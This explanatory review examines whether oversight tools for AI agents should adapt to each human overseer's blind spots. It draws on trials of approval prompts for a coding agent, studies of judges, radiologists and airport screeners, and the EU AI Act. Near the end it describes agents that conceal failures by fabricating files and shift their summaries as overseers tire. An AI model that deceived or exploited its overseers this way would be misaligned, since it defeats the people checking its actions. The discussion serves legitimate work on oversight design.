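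The random version makes this a better test than most because it separates the effect of good timing from the effect of occasional help. The reversed version is a less useful comparison because no organization would use a system that deliberately directs help away from the moments when people seem to need it.

The improvement also depended on what the explanations contained. Someone who doesn't know how a turbocharger works can answer a question about one correctly after reading a good description. An overseer of an AI agent benefits in the same way only if the tool can explain the risk correctly, and a tool that can do that could often block the action without the overseer.

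More importantly, the software looked for signs that a person was struggling, and people said after each question whether they had needed help. Both methods can find difficulties that people feel. Overseer A may feel no difficulty when approving an attempt to read a password, because nothing about it seems wrong. Help that arrives when A is struggling could therefore improve A's decisions on confusing actions without correcting the blind spot.

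### Approval prompts for coding agents

None of these experiments involved people overseeing AI agents that take actions. Anthropic ran the largest published test of that kind, comparing people's answers to Claude Code's approval prompts with the automated check that now replaces most of those prompts.

Users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39% of plans. They may pay more attention to plans, but they may also reject a safe plan because they want something else.

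To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

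The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of them blocked the command, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated check blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Automated check allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

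People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, only about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone.

Detection also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible reason, but people who had seen that many prompts may also have differed from the others, for example by working faster. The automated check performed equally well throughout.

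The trial was large and had a clear right answer, but it probably underestimates what a motivated overseer can do. The testers worked in someone else's test environment, where a destructive command could not harm their own projects. Anthropic was also comparing its own product with the manual approval it wanted to replace. The announcement gives no false alarm rates for this trial, so it shows how many dangerous commands each side caught but not how many harmless ones each would have stopped.

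Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This supports the trial's result under more realistic conditions, but users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

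The trial did not test tailoring. Testers saw ordinary prompts, and the announcement doesn't mention adjusting the automated check to a tester's record. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, which is too few to reveal a personal weakness. A problem that more than 86% of people miss is not one person's blind spot, so it makes more sense to improve the check for everyone.

The announcement does show how users customize the tool. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands without approval. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed any command, or any program in a language such as Python, which can do nearly as much. The automated mode suspends such broad rules while it is on, because they could let dangerous commands bypass the check. This limits how far a user's own settings can weaken oversight.

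Teams using the automated mode also completed about 25% more code changes. This benefits the people doing the work, but it doesn't measure whether the changes were safe. Teams that were already more productive may have been quicker to adopt the mode.

### Hospital alerts and the missing measurement of harm

Hospital software that hides alerts based on clinicians' past responses resembles tailored oversight more closely, but the evidence on its effects is weaker. For example, the filter that could remove 54% of medication alerts was tested on whether it kept the alerts that users heeded. That test doesn't show how many of the hidden alerts were correct.

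A filter could hide many useful warnings. Suppose it hides 540 of a hospital's 1,000 alerts, and clinicians would have overridden nearly all of those 540. In the study of drug interaction alerts, 32% of overrides were inappropriate. If the same share of the hidden alerts deserved attention, the filter would hide about 170 useful warnings.

This calculation combines different hospitals and kinds of alert, so it is only an illustration. A good filter might hide mainly useless alerts, which would make the true number much lower. Clinicians would have ignored most of the hidden warnings, so the immediate harm might be small. With fewer interruptions, they might pay more attention to the alerts that remained. No trial across several hospitals has measured whether these effects together would leave patients better or worse off.

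### Which studies tested correction of a known bias?

The studies used different information about each person and defined success differently. Only one measured individuals' tendency to accept wrong answers and then tested whether help designed for that tendency reduced its effects.

| Study or system | What the help responded to | What the researchers measured | Did it test correction of a known individual bias? |
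|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | Responses to two planted errors | Accuracy, speed, perceived helpfulness | Yes, for general over-reliance |
| *Adjust for Trust* | Trust reported after the previous decision | Accuracy, reliance | No, it tested a momentary state |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Need for cognition and the AI's certainty, among other things | Accuracy, learning | No, need for cognition is not a bias |
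| Li and colleagues | Predicted reactions to comments | Accuracy, reliance, number of comments | No, the model came from other people's behavior |
| Li and Yin | Predicted reactions of a typical person | Accuracy, fairness, ratings | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | Personality, background and values | Movement toward the advice, ratings | No, there was no right answer |
| Liu and colleagues | Physical signs of difficulty | Accuracy, acceptance, ratings | No, it tested a momentary state |
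| Anthropic's automated check | The agent's action | Dangerous commands blocked, amount of work completed | No |
| Hospital alert filters | Past responses to alerts | Alerts removed, agreement with users | No |

Even the one positive case concerns a general habit and a fictional task, and the software reduced errors by hiding advice already known to be wrong. None of these studies identified a kind of problem that a particular overseer tended to miss and then tested whether tailored help led that person to catch it more often.

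## Does tailoring make oversight uneven?

Oversight is uneven even when every overseer sees the same screen, and some of the clearest evidence comes from courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled it in 18% of cases.

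A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply by releasing more people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the researchers could estimate their behavior from the records of different judges. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it did, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The remaining 10% of judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm.

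Radiologists also vary widely. In one experiment, 140 of them estimated the probability of 15 conditions from chest X-rays, with and without an AI model's predictions. Without AI, individual radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, and their hit rates ranged from 20% to 93%. The AI's predictions reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3, though some of that spread is probably due to chance.

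It is harder to tell how much overseers of coding agents differ. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible tests did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects with usable results. The reported totals imply that six people fixed both defects, 16 fixed one and 14 fixed none. If all 36 had been equally good, chance would have produced almost the same split, with five or six people fixing both, about 17 fixing one and about 13 fixing none. They may still have differed in skill, but two defects per person are far too few to identify the weak overseers.

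### Can a simple trait predict who needs help?

The judges who outperformed the algorithm had about as many years of experience as the others, and similar demographics and political affiliations. The one notable difference was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Tailoring an interface by job title may therefore miss who benefits from help, and an employer may need a record of each person's mistakes. The judges who outperformed the algorithm also overruled it about as often as the others did, and for similar defendants, so a tool that recorded only how often each judge disagreed could not have distinguished the two groups.

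Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI either. When the researchers combined all three to predict who would benefit more, the group they picked improved by 0.07 points and the other group by 0.09.

Even a radiologist's skill without AI was a poor predictor of how much AI helped. Skill and benefit were not significantly related when the researchers measured them on separate X-rays. When they used the same X-rays for both, the radiologists who had done badly seemed to gain the most, but this was regression to the mean, which also undermines the leveling result in the 2009 vehicle experiment. The researchers recommended testing each radiologist's response to AI directly before deciding who should have it.

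Skill at the task helps predict who catches problems. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the six beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced ones 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results suggest that less skilled programmers might need more help, but they don't show who would benefit from it.

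Psychological traits have not proved more useful. The evidence is weak for both complacency potential and attentional control, the ability to focus attention and shift it between tasks. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, tested the attentional control of 303 students by questionnaire and selected 18 low scorers and 18 high scorers. These students had to distinguish target lines and tones from similar ones, and could choose how much of the work to leave to a program that was right 90% of the time. Low scorers spent 44% of their time on the most automated setting they could choose, compared with 29% for high scorers. The abstract presents this difference in preference as a finding, but the interaction between attentional control and the chosen setting was not statistically significant.

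In a second experiment, Thropp and colleagues assigned 32 other students to one of two settings. The more automated setting led to better detection overall, and the benefit did not differ significantly between low and high scorers. The trait may be related to what people want, but this experiment gave no reason to assign low and high scorers different settings. Thropp and colleagues also concluded that people do better with an assigned setting than with a chosen one, but that comparison is less reliable because it uses different people from two separate experiments.

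### How to measure unevenness

A smaller gap between overseers' hit rates, the obvious measure of unevenness, isn't always an improvement. The table shows three invented results of tailoring for overseers A and B from earlier. On a common interface, A catches 20% of attempts to read passwords or keys, and B catches 80%.

| Interface | A catches | B catches | Gap (points) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
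| Common | 20% | 80% | 60 | 50% |
| Tailored, extra help reaches A | 60% | 80% | 20 | 70% |
| Tailored, only B responds to the help | 20% | 95% | 75 | 57.5% |
| Tailored, B loses useful prompts | 20% | 30% | 10 | 25% |

The last row has the smallest gap and the worst oversight. The row above it has the widest gap, but every overseer does at least as well as on the common interface. An employer should therefore look at the lowest hit rate for each serious kind of problem and the total number of problems missed, as well as the gap.

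A gap between overseers can also reflect caution rather than ability. In both of Thropp and colleagues' experiments, students with high attentional control were more reluctant to call something a target, which tends to produce fewer false alarms but more misses. If two overseers differ only in caution, changing the instructions about when to flag something may work better than changing what either of them sees. Comparing their false alarm rates as well as their hit rates would show whether the gap reflects caution or ability.

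Small samples exaggerate the differences between overseers. Suppose ten overseers all have a true hit rate of 75% and each is tested on 20 known problems. By luck alone, the best and worst results will typically be about 30 percentage points apart. A tool that tailored its help to those results would show these overseers different screens even though their true hit rates are the same.

### One overseer or two?

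The harm from unevenness depends on how an organization divides the work. Suppose an uneven team has two overseers with hit rates of 98% and 52%, and an even team has two with hit rates of 80% and 70%. Both teams average 75%.

If each case goes to one overseer and each team's two overseers split the cases equally, both teams miss 25% of problems overall. But the weaker overseer on the uneven team misses 48% of the problems in their queue. If that person always works nights or handles one group of customers, most of the team's misses will affect the same people.

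If both overseers review every case independently and either can stop an action, a problem gets through only when both miss it:

**share missed by both = (1 − first hit rate) × (1 − second hit rate)**

Suppose two overseers both review every action, and their mistakes are independent. If they miss 2% and 48% of harmful actions, together they miss 0.02 × 0.48, or about 1%. A more even team, whose members miss 20% and 30%, misses 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%. Both teams have the same average miss rate of 25%, but the uneven team does better because its stronger overseer reviews every action. Unevenness therefore matters most where one person decides alone. Double review also produces more false alarms. If each overseer independently flags 5% of harmless actions, the pair will flag almost 10%.

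The formula also fails if the two overseers tend to miss the same problems. In the example, overseers A and B each catch 76 of the 100 harmful actions, but A is better at catching destructive commands and B is better at catching attempts to read passwords or keys. If their misses are otherwise independent, about 5 of the 100 actions will get past both. If A is instead paired with someone who has the same strengths and weaknesses, about 14 will get past both, including 13 of the 20 attempts to read passwords or keys. All three people have the same overall hit rate, so a manager who looked only at that rate would think the two pairs were equally good.

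Tailoring can reduce or increase the overlap in what two similar reviewers miss. A tool that gives one of them extra help with passwords reduces it. But if the tool learns from both reviewers' approvals and stops asking either of them about passwords, the second review adds nothing for that kind of problem.

### Does help level people up or widen the gap?

Studies of medical imaging often find that AI helps less experienced readers more. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a comparison of radiologists in Singapore, AI raised the hit rate of senior residents from 55.4% to 64.1% and that of junior residents from 56.9% to 61.6%. The hit rate of consultants, who are fully qualified specialists, rose from 68.5% to 70.5%, a change that could be due to chance. The gap between consultants and senior residents fell from 13.1 to 6.4 percentage points. *AI-Assisted Fracture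 Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a review, also concludes that AI narrows the gap between inexperienced and expert readers without eliminating it.

These comparisons often rely on very few people. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more, but many studies had only one reader in an experience group. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung scans, found gains of 17.4 points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. It warns against concluding that juniors benefit more, because only one study reported results for seniors and the studies defined "junior" differently. The experiment with 140 radiologists did not find that less experienced readers gained more. The results may differ because experience matters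 more when a study compares specialists with trainees or doctors from other fields.

Outside medicine, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,174 adults in Argentina on a business problem. Without AI, more educated participants outperformed less educated ones by 0.548 standard deviations. With an AI assistant, the gap fell by about three-quarters, to 0.139. But the assistant could do much of the analysis and writing itself, whereas an overseer has to judge whether such work is right. When the participants who had used AI then answered questions about the problem without it, the more educated group was ahead by 0.200.

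Other studies have found wider gaps. Cruces and colleagues cite a study by Daniotti and others of more than 160,000 software developers, in which the productivity gains from AI went mainly to experienced developers. They also cite an experiment by Otis and others in which AI advice helped Kenyan entrepreneurs who were already doing well and harmed those who were doing badly.

How AI divides the work may partly explain the disagreement. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment with 40 sales agents in which a chatbot filtered out uninterested customers. Skilled agents benefited most, while less skilled ones became slower because they were left with the difficult customers. In another study, a chatbot that worked alongside customer support agents mostly helped the less skilled. An automated check that handles an AI agent's routine actions and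 sends only the doubtful ones to a person is more like the sales filter, so it could widen the gap between skilled and less skilled overseers even if everyone uses the same version.

Giving everyone the same explanation can also have uneven effects. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that novices tended to accept too much of the AI's advice and experienced tutors too little. Written explanations made people more willing to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Such explanations might therefore help experienced tutors and harm novices, which is an argument for tailoring.

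All these studies gave everyone the same kind of AI, so they can't show what tailoring adds. The experiment by Swaroop and colleagues comes closest to testing this directly. Compared with always showing the AI's advice first, tailored help narrowed the gap between over-reliers and other participants from about 12 points to about 2. But a third of that change came from the other participants scoring lower, so performance became more even without improving overall.

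No study appears to have measured whether tailoring narrows or widens gaps between people who oversee AI agents. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

### Can one standard cover two different screens?

Suppose A and B approve the same dangerous command, but the tool highlighted the danger only for B. Blaming them equally seems unfair. At the Dagstuhl seminar that Langer and colleagues describe, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argued that effective oversight requires enough control over the system, access to the relevant information and suitable intentions. They connect these conditions closely to moral responsibility. If the tool removed the crucial detail from A's screen, A lacked access to that information, and much of the responsibility lies with whoever designed or approved the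 tool.

The case is less clear if A could have found the detail with one click, because A still had access to it but was less likely to notice it. What people have just seen can also affect what they catch. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came between the two. The second figure comes from six people, so the true difference may be much smaller. Still, it would be unwise to assume that two people with the same training but different screens had the same chance of catching a problem.

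A sensible approach is to hold the organization and the individual to different standards. The organization should ensure that every combination of overseer and screen reaches the same minimum hit rate for each serious kind of problem. The individual should answer for what they did with the information and time they had. Otherwise, an organization could give someone a poor screen and then blame them for missing what the screen left out.

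Putting more pressure on people may not improve their judgment. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. Overseers who fear blame might likewise follow whatever their screen recommends, which would make any flaw in the tailoring more harmful.

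### Reconstructing what each overseer saw

To assess an individual overseer fairly, an auditor must know what was on the overseer's screen. This was relatively easy in the bail study because judges generally decided before the hearing, using a standard report. Angelova and colleagues collected copies of these reports, so they knew most of what each judge had known. With a tailored interface, the auditor would need a separate record of what was shown for every decision.

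Gaube and colleagues propose a template for documenting who oversees an AI system and how, and give the example of software that records diagnoses for later audits. For a tailored tool, a record of decisions isn't enough. The log would also need to include:

- the screen as the overseer saw it, including the order and timing of any alerts
- what the tool hid, shortened or approved by itself
- the overseer's profile at that moment and the version of the software that used it
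- what the overseer opened, and when
- what the common interface would have shown

Saving the screen is safer than recreating it later, because the profile and the software may both change before the audit. The last item lets the auditor check whether tailoring made a difference. If the common interface would have highlighted the dangerous command and A's version did not, the tailoring may have contributed to the mistake. Even with a complete log, the auditor can see only what information was available to A and can't tell whether A understood it.

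Auditors also need comparable cases. Angelova and colleagues could compare judges because the court assigned cases almost at random. If a tool sends the hardest cases to the best overseers, those overseers may appear to perform worst. Assigning a small share of cases at random would allow a fair comparison.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out the EU's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI, but it doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For high-risk AI built into certain regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028.

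The amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leave the wording of Article 14 unchanged but allow the European Commission to limit the article's requirements for some products if other EU safety law gives at least equivalent protection. They also revise a separate duty to help staff learn about AI. This duty does not require employers to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of knowledge, so it sets no minimum standard for the weakest overseer. Langer and colleagues note that organizations using high-risk AI must still assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

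Article 14 neither requires nor forbids tailoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and stop the system safely. A tailored tool that approved actions without showing them to anyone could make it hard for overseers to do so in time.

The article also names automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that overseers must remain aware of their own tendency towards it, and that traditional compliance tests can't easily check this. An overseer can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it. It is also hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular mistake. A tool that measured how much each overseer relied on the system could provide better evidence than a training certificate, but only if it had a record of which outputs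 were wrong.

The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, interprets "separately" to mean that each person must check the match independently, not just countersign a colleague's decision.

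The rule protects people the way double review helped the uneven team, because a false match gets through only if both reviewers accept it. But it doesn't require the two reviewers to have different strengths or screens. If both tend to confuse the same kinds of faces, or the same tool hides the same doubts from both, they can comply with the law and still make the same mistake.

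## How can a tailored tool be made to correct blind spots?

A tailored tool can correct a blind spot only if it has evidence of what the overseer missed. The overseer's own approvals can't provide that evidence, so it has to come from planted errors, audits or later outcomes.

### Where evidence of misses can come from

A seeded error is a problem that someone plants in the work to test whether the overseer catches it. Whoever plants it knows the right answer, so the tool can count every miss, even for problems that almost never occur naturally. Seeding can be harmless, as it was in the trial of Claude Code's approval prompts. But people may catch a seeded error because it looks fake, and designers can plant only the kinds of problem they have thought of.

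Random audits avoid both weaknesses. A competent colleague re-examines a random sample of real decisions, including approvals, and may find problems nobody expected. But serious problems are rare, so audits need large samples. Suppose 1 in 200 agent actions is harmful, and the harmful ones are split evenly among ten kinds. To find 20 of one kind, auditors would have to check about 40,000 actions, which would take an overseer who reviews 100 a week almost eight years. The auditor may also have the same blind spot as the overseer.

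An organization can also wait to see what goes wrong. Outcomes take little effort to collect and concern real damage, but they arrive late and are incomplete. If an overseer blocks an action, nobody learns whether it would have done harm, so outcomes can reveal misses but rarely false alarms. They also overrepresent visible damage. People will soon notice a deleted database, but they may never trace a stolen password back to the approval that exposed it. Outcomes would therefore provide little evidence of A's particular weakness.

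These sources work best together. Seeded errors can measure each overseer's blind spots, audits can find new kinds of problem to seed, and outcomes can show whether the seeded errors resemble the ones that do damage.

### Fake threats in real luggage

Airports have used seeded errors on a large scale for years. Real bombs and guns rarely appear in luggage, so many airports insert prerecorded X-ray images of threats into the images of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note that many countries require this, and that it is also used to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

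When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the fake image removed. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The fakes may also improve detection directly, since people are worse at finding things that rarely appear.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1,199,838 fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many fakes it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of chance. The table gives the number of fakes each screener had to see within half a year.

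| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

The numbers roughly doubled because the average hit rate rose and screeners' scores bunched near the top. The screeners may have become more skilled or more familiar with the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90%. Seeded errors for overseers of AI would also need to be replaced as they become too easy, since a test that nearly everyone passes can't show who needs help.

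Screeners' scores on the fakes also have to predict how well they catch real threats. It was uncertain whether they would, because screeners in an earlier study by Riz à Porta and colleagues thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Buser and colleagues compared scores on the fakes with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items. The odds of catching an item were 1.46 times as high for screeners whose hit rate on the fakes was one standard deviation higher (the paper's text gives 1.48, but its detailed results give 1.46). Starting from 79%, that would mean catching about 85%.

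Each screener faced only about 2.5 covert tests in four years, far too few to judge anyone individually. But the pooled results from hundreds of screeners showed that the fakes were a valid measure of performance. Organizations that oversee AI agents could likewise give each person many inexpensive seeded errors and check the results against a few realistic tests pooled across the whole staff.

### How many seeded errors does it take?

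The airport figures concern one overall hit rate, but a blind spot concerns one kind of problem, so the tool needs enough seeded errors of each kind. Suppose two overseers have true hit rates of 0.5 and 0.8 for one kind, and each sees 20 examples. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between their results would typically vary by chance, is:

**√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.14**

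The true difference of 0.3 is just over two standard errors, roughly the usual minimum for ruling out chance. Testing each person on ten kinds of problem would therefore take 200 seeded errors, and the test for any one kind would still fail to confirm a gap this large almost half the time.

Comparing each person with a large group of colleagues works better, because the group's average is much less uncertain. Suppose colleagues catch 80% of one kind of error, and the tool flags anyone who catches 12 or fewer out of 20. It would flag 87% of overseers whose true hit rate is 50%, and only 3% of those whose true rate is 80%. But if the tool tested ten kinds of error this way, an overseer with no blind spots would still have a 28% chance of at least one false flag. A flag should therefore lead to more testing before anyone draws conclusions about the person.

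The time needed may be a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic. At two seeded errors a week, seeding 200 would take nearly two years, and both the overseer and the agent may have changed by then. Airport screeners saw an average of 345 fakes each in half a year, but only because each examined roughly 12,000 bags.

The tool could test in stages, first seeding five errors of each kind, then 20 new ones only for kinds where the overseer missed at least two. For someone with a true hit rate of 50% on one kind and 80% on the other nine, this would take about 114 seeded errors on average, compared with 200 if the tool seeded 20 of every kind. But the first stage would overlook the blind spot about 19% of the time. The final estimate should use only the 20 new errors, to avoid regression to the mean.

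### Training that follows each screener's mistakes

Some airports use training software that adapts to what each screener misses. One program, X-Ray Tutor, starts with threats seen from an easy angle in uncluttered bags. As a screener gets better at finding an object, the software rotates it, covers it with other items and puts it in more complicated bags. After every answer, the screener sees whether they were right and can view a picture of any threat they missed.

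Michel, de Ruiter and colleagues, in *Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners*, tested 97 screeners before, during and after about eight months of this training. Detection improved substantially, mainly because hit rates rose, and screeners found threats faster. But the study had no comparison group, and one of the researchers, Adrian Schwaninger, had written the article describing how the software works.

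Two experiments with comparison groups provide better evidence. At two mid-sized European airports, 209 and 163 screeners trained for about 20 minutes a week with either X-Ray Tutor, which is adaptive, or a conventional program. The groups started out about equal, but after three months the average screener using X-Ray Tutor did better than about 85% of the comparison group at both airports. The conventional program produced no measurable gain at one airport and a small one at the other. The researchers withheld the detection rates for security reasons and reported only effect sizes.

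Adaptation may not explain this advantage. The conventional programs also had fewer threats, showed them from fewer angles and always put them in the same bags. X-Ray Tutor users had practiced on half of the threats in the test and on a screen much like the test's. They also improved on the other half, but the researchers had designed those threats to be similar in shape to the ones in the training.

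Detection improved most for homemade bombs. Screeners initially detected them much less often than guns, but after six months of adaptive training they detected them slightly better than guns. Detection improved least for knives, which are small and have few distinctive features. Screeners in general were weak at finding bombs, so this was a shared weakness rather than a personal blind spot. The results are group averages, so they don't show whether each screener improved most on the threats that person used to miss.

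A similar course for overseer A might start with an obvious command to open a password file and progress to attempts buried in long setup scripts, with an explanation after each answer. Seeded errors could then test whether A had learned. Because seeded errors can't do damage, the tool could safely highlight some and not others. The results would show how often A notices such attempts with and without help, and whether A has come to depend on the highlight.

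### Limits on what a profile may change

Even a good profile will sometimes be wrong, so designers need to limit the harm it can do. They can start with a short list of alerts that no profile may suppress, for actions such as deleting a database or reading a password. The tool could still give A extra help with these alerts. Mitchell and colleagues propose a related rule, under which an agent must get explicit verification before it takes a consequential step. No one seems to have directly tested how many more problems such a rule would catch. The list brings back some of the interruptions that tailoring was meant to remove, and it can't protect against dangers that nobody put on it.

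To keep gathering evidence on other kinds of action, the tool can send a random share of them for review, whatever the profile recommends. If it would normally hide 1,000 actions a month, it might still send 50 of them to a person. An overseer with a blind spot will approve most of the harmful ones, which would seem to confirm that the tool was right to hide them, so someone else must judge these actions or the tool must mix in seeded errors. The method is also slow, since reviewing 300 of the hidden actions would take six months. Even if reviewers found nothing harmful in those 300, as many as 1% of the rest could still be harmful.

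The profile can also help choose a second reviewer with different strengths, such as B for the password requests that A approves. This takes up B's time, and the organization may come to depend on B to catch one kind of danger. Mitchell and colleagues add that an overseer should not benefit from the AI's output being approved. That is hard to arrange for coding agents, because the programmer who approves a command usually wants the task finished.

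Another of their proposals is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's or, with a coding agent, before they see its reasons for a command. This helps identify why someone missed a problem, though it doesn't cure the blind spot. If A records that a seeded password request is safe, A needs to learn what such requests look like. If A records that it is dangerous but approves it after reading the agent's explanation, more training on passwords probably won't help, because the explanation changed A's mind. Deciding twice takes time, so it makes sense to require this only for serious actions and a random sample of others.

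### Should overseers choose their own settings?

Overseers should be able to see what the tool has concluded about them and correct any mistakes. Montgomery's experiments suggest that changes can confuse people who have no part in making them. Letting overseers choose their own settings may seem a natural next step.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested one version of this idea in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. For each mission, students chose between two uninhabited vehicles, with advice from software that was right 80% of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the software gave to factors such as fuel use. The detailed display also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor and how it had calculated the scores. Students could choose which display to use in some missions but not in others.

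Participants chose the detailed display in 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. They were no better at telling right advice from wrong when they could choose the display than with either fixed display. In the first experiment, they also rated their workload higher when they had the choice.

This is limited evidence against giving people a choice, because the detailed display had no clear overall advantage in these experiments either, so there was little to gain by choosing it well. The students were also novices, and experts might choose differently. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments with similar tasks, a fixed detailed display did improve accuracy, but only by helping people accept correct advice. It also made them more inclined to agree with the software, and it didn't help them reject incorrect advice, which an overseer must do to catch an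 AI's mistakes.

In the first experiment, the students tended to ask for details on missions they expected to be difficult. The missions they asked about had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. Higher stakes made no significant difference to whether they asked. Overseer A, who doesn't find password requests difficult, would therefore rarely ask for details about them.

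Tatasciore and colleagues suggest studying whether people would choose better if they saw an estimate of each mission's difficulty, perhaps based on their own past performance. A tool could similarly tell A, "You missed 16 of 20 known password requests," and then offer more detail. Overseers could be allowed to add help at any time but required to get a colleague's agreement before turning off a correction for a serious kind of problem.

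### Fatigue, and agents that respond to it

Mitchell and colleagues list these safeguards alongside training, breaks, rotation, incentives and limits on what agents may do alone. They do not test any of these remedies.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several signs that an overseer's attention is fading. Reviews may get faster while the approval rate stays the same, disagreements may become less common, or the overseer may stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. All of these are ambiguous, since an experienced overseer also works faster and an improving agent deserves fewer objections. Missing an error that was planted as a test is more direct evidence, and they propose that the overseer could then be given a break, a different task or retraining.

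The timing of the misses can help determine which of these to use. If A catches 20% of password requests both at the start of a shift and two hours later, a break won't help. If A starts at 80% and falls to 20%, the problem is fatigue, and a lesson about passwords won't fix it. Regular rotation doesn't require detecting fatigue. Screeners at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study usually changed positions about every 20 minutes.

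Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring the agent for changes as the overseer tires. Its summaries might become more confident, easier to skim, or longer and denser. This could mean that the agent is adapting to weak oversight or encouraging it, or that the tasks late in a session are different. Researchers could check by replaying the same task with replies from an alert overseer and from a tired one. If the work is identical and the summary still changes, the agent is responding to the overseer.

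A related check compares the agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files. A record of A's blind spots would help an agent conceal failures from A, so the monitoring tool should store it where the agent can't read it. This protection is incomplete because the agent may still learn A's habits from A's replies.

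### Surveillance, gaming and unwelcome friction

To correct a worker's blind spots, a tool needs a detailed record of that worker's failures. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Buser and colleagues report that some airports already reward or penalize screeners for their scores on the fake threats, and that the European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

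Their own results suggest how unfair this could be. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, for measurements that have consequences for individuals. In the last half-year of their data, 82% of screeners had seen too few fakes to reach 0.8, and none had seen enough to reach 0.9. Results for a single kind of problem would be even less reliable. An employer could reduce the harm by using the results only to choose help and training, deleting old results, and retesting people before any decision about their jobs. This would limit what the employer could do about a careless overseer, but it would give people less reason to fear the tests.

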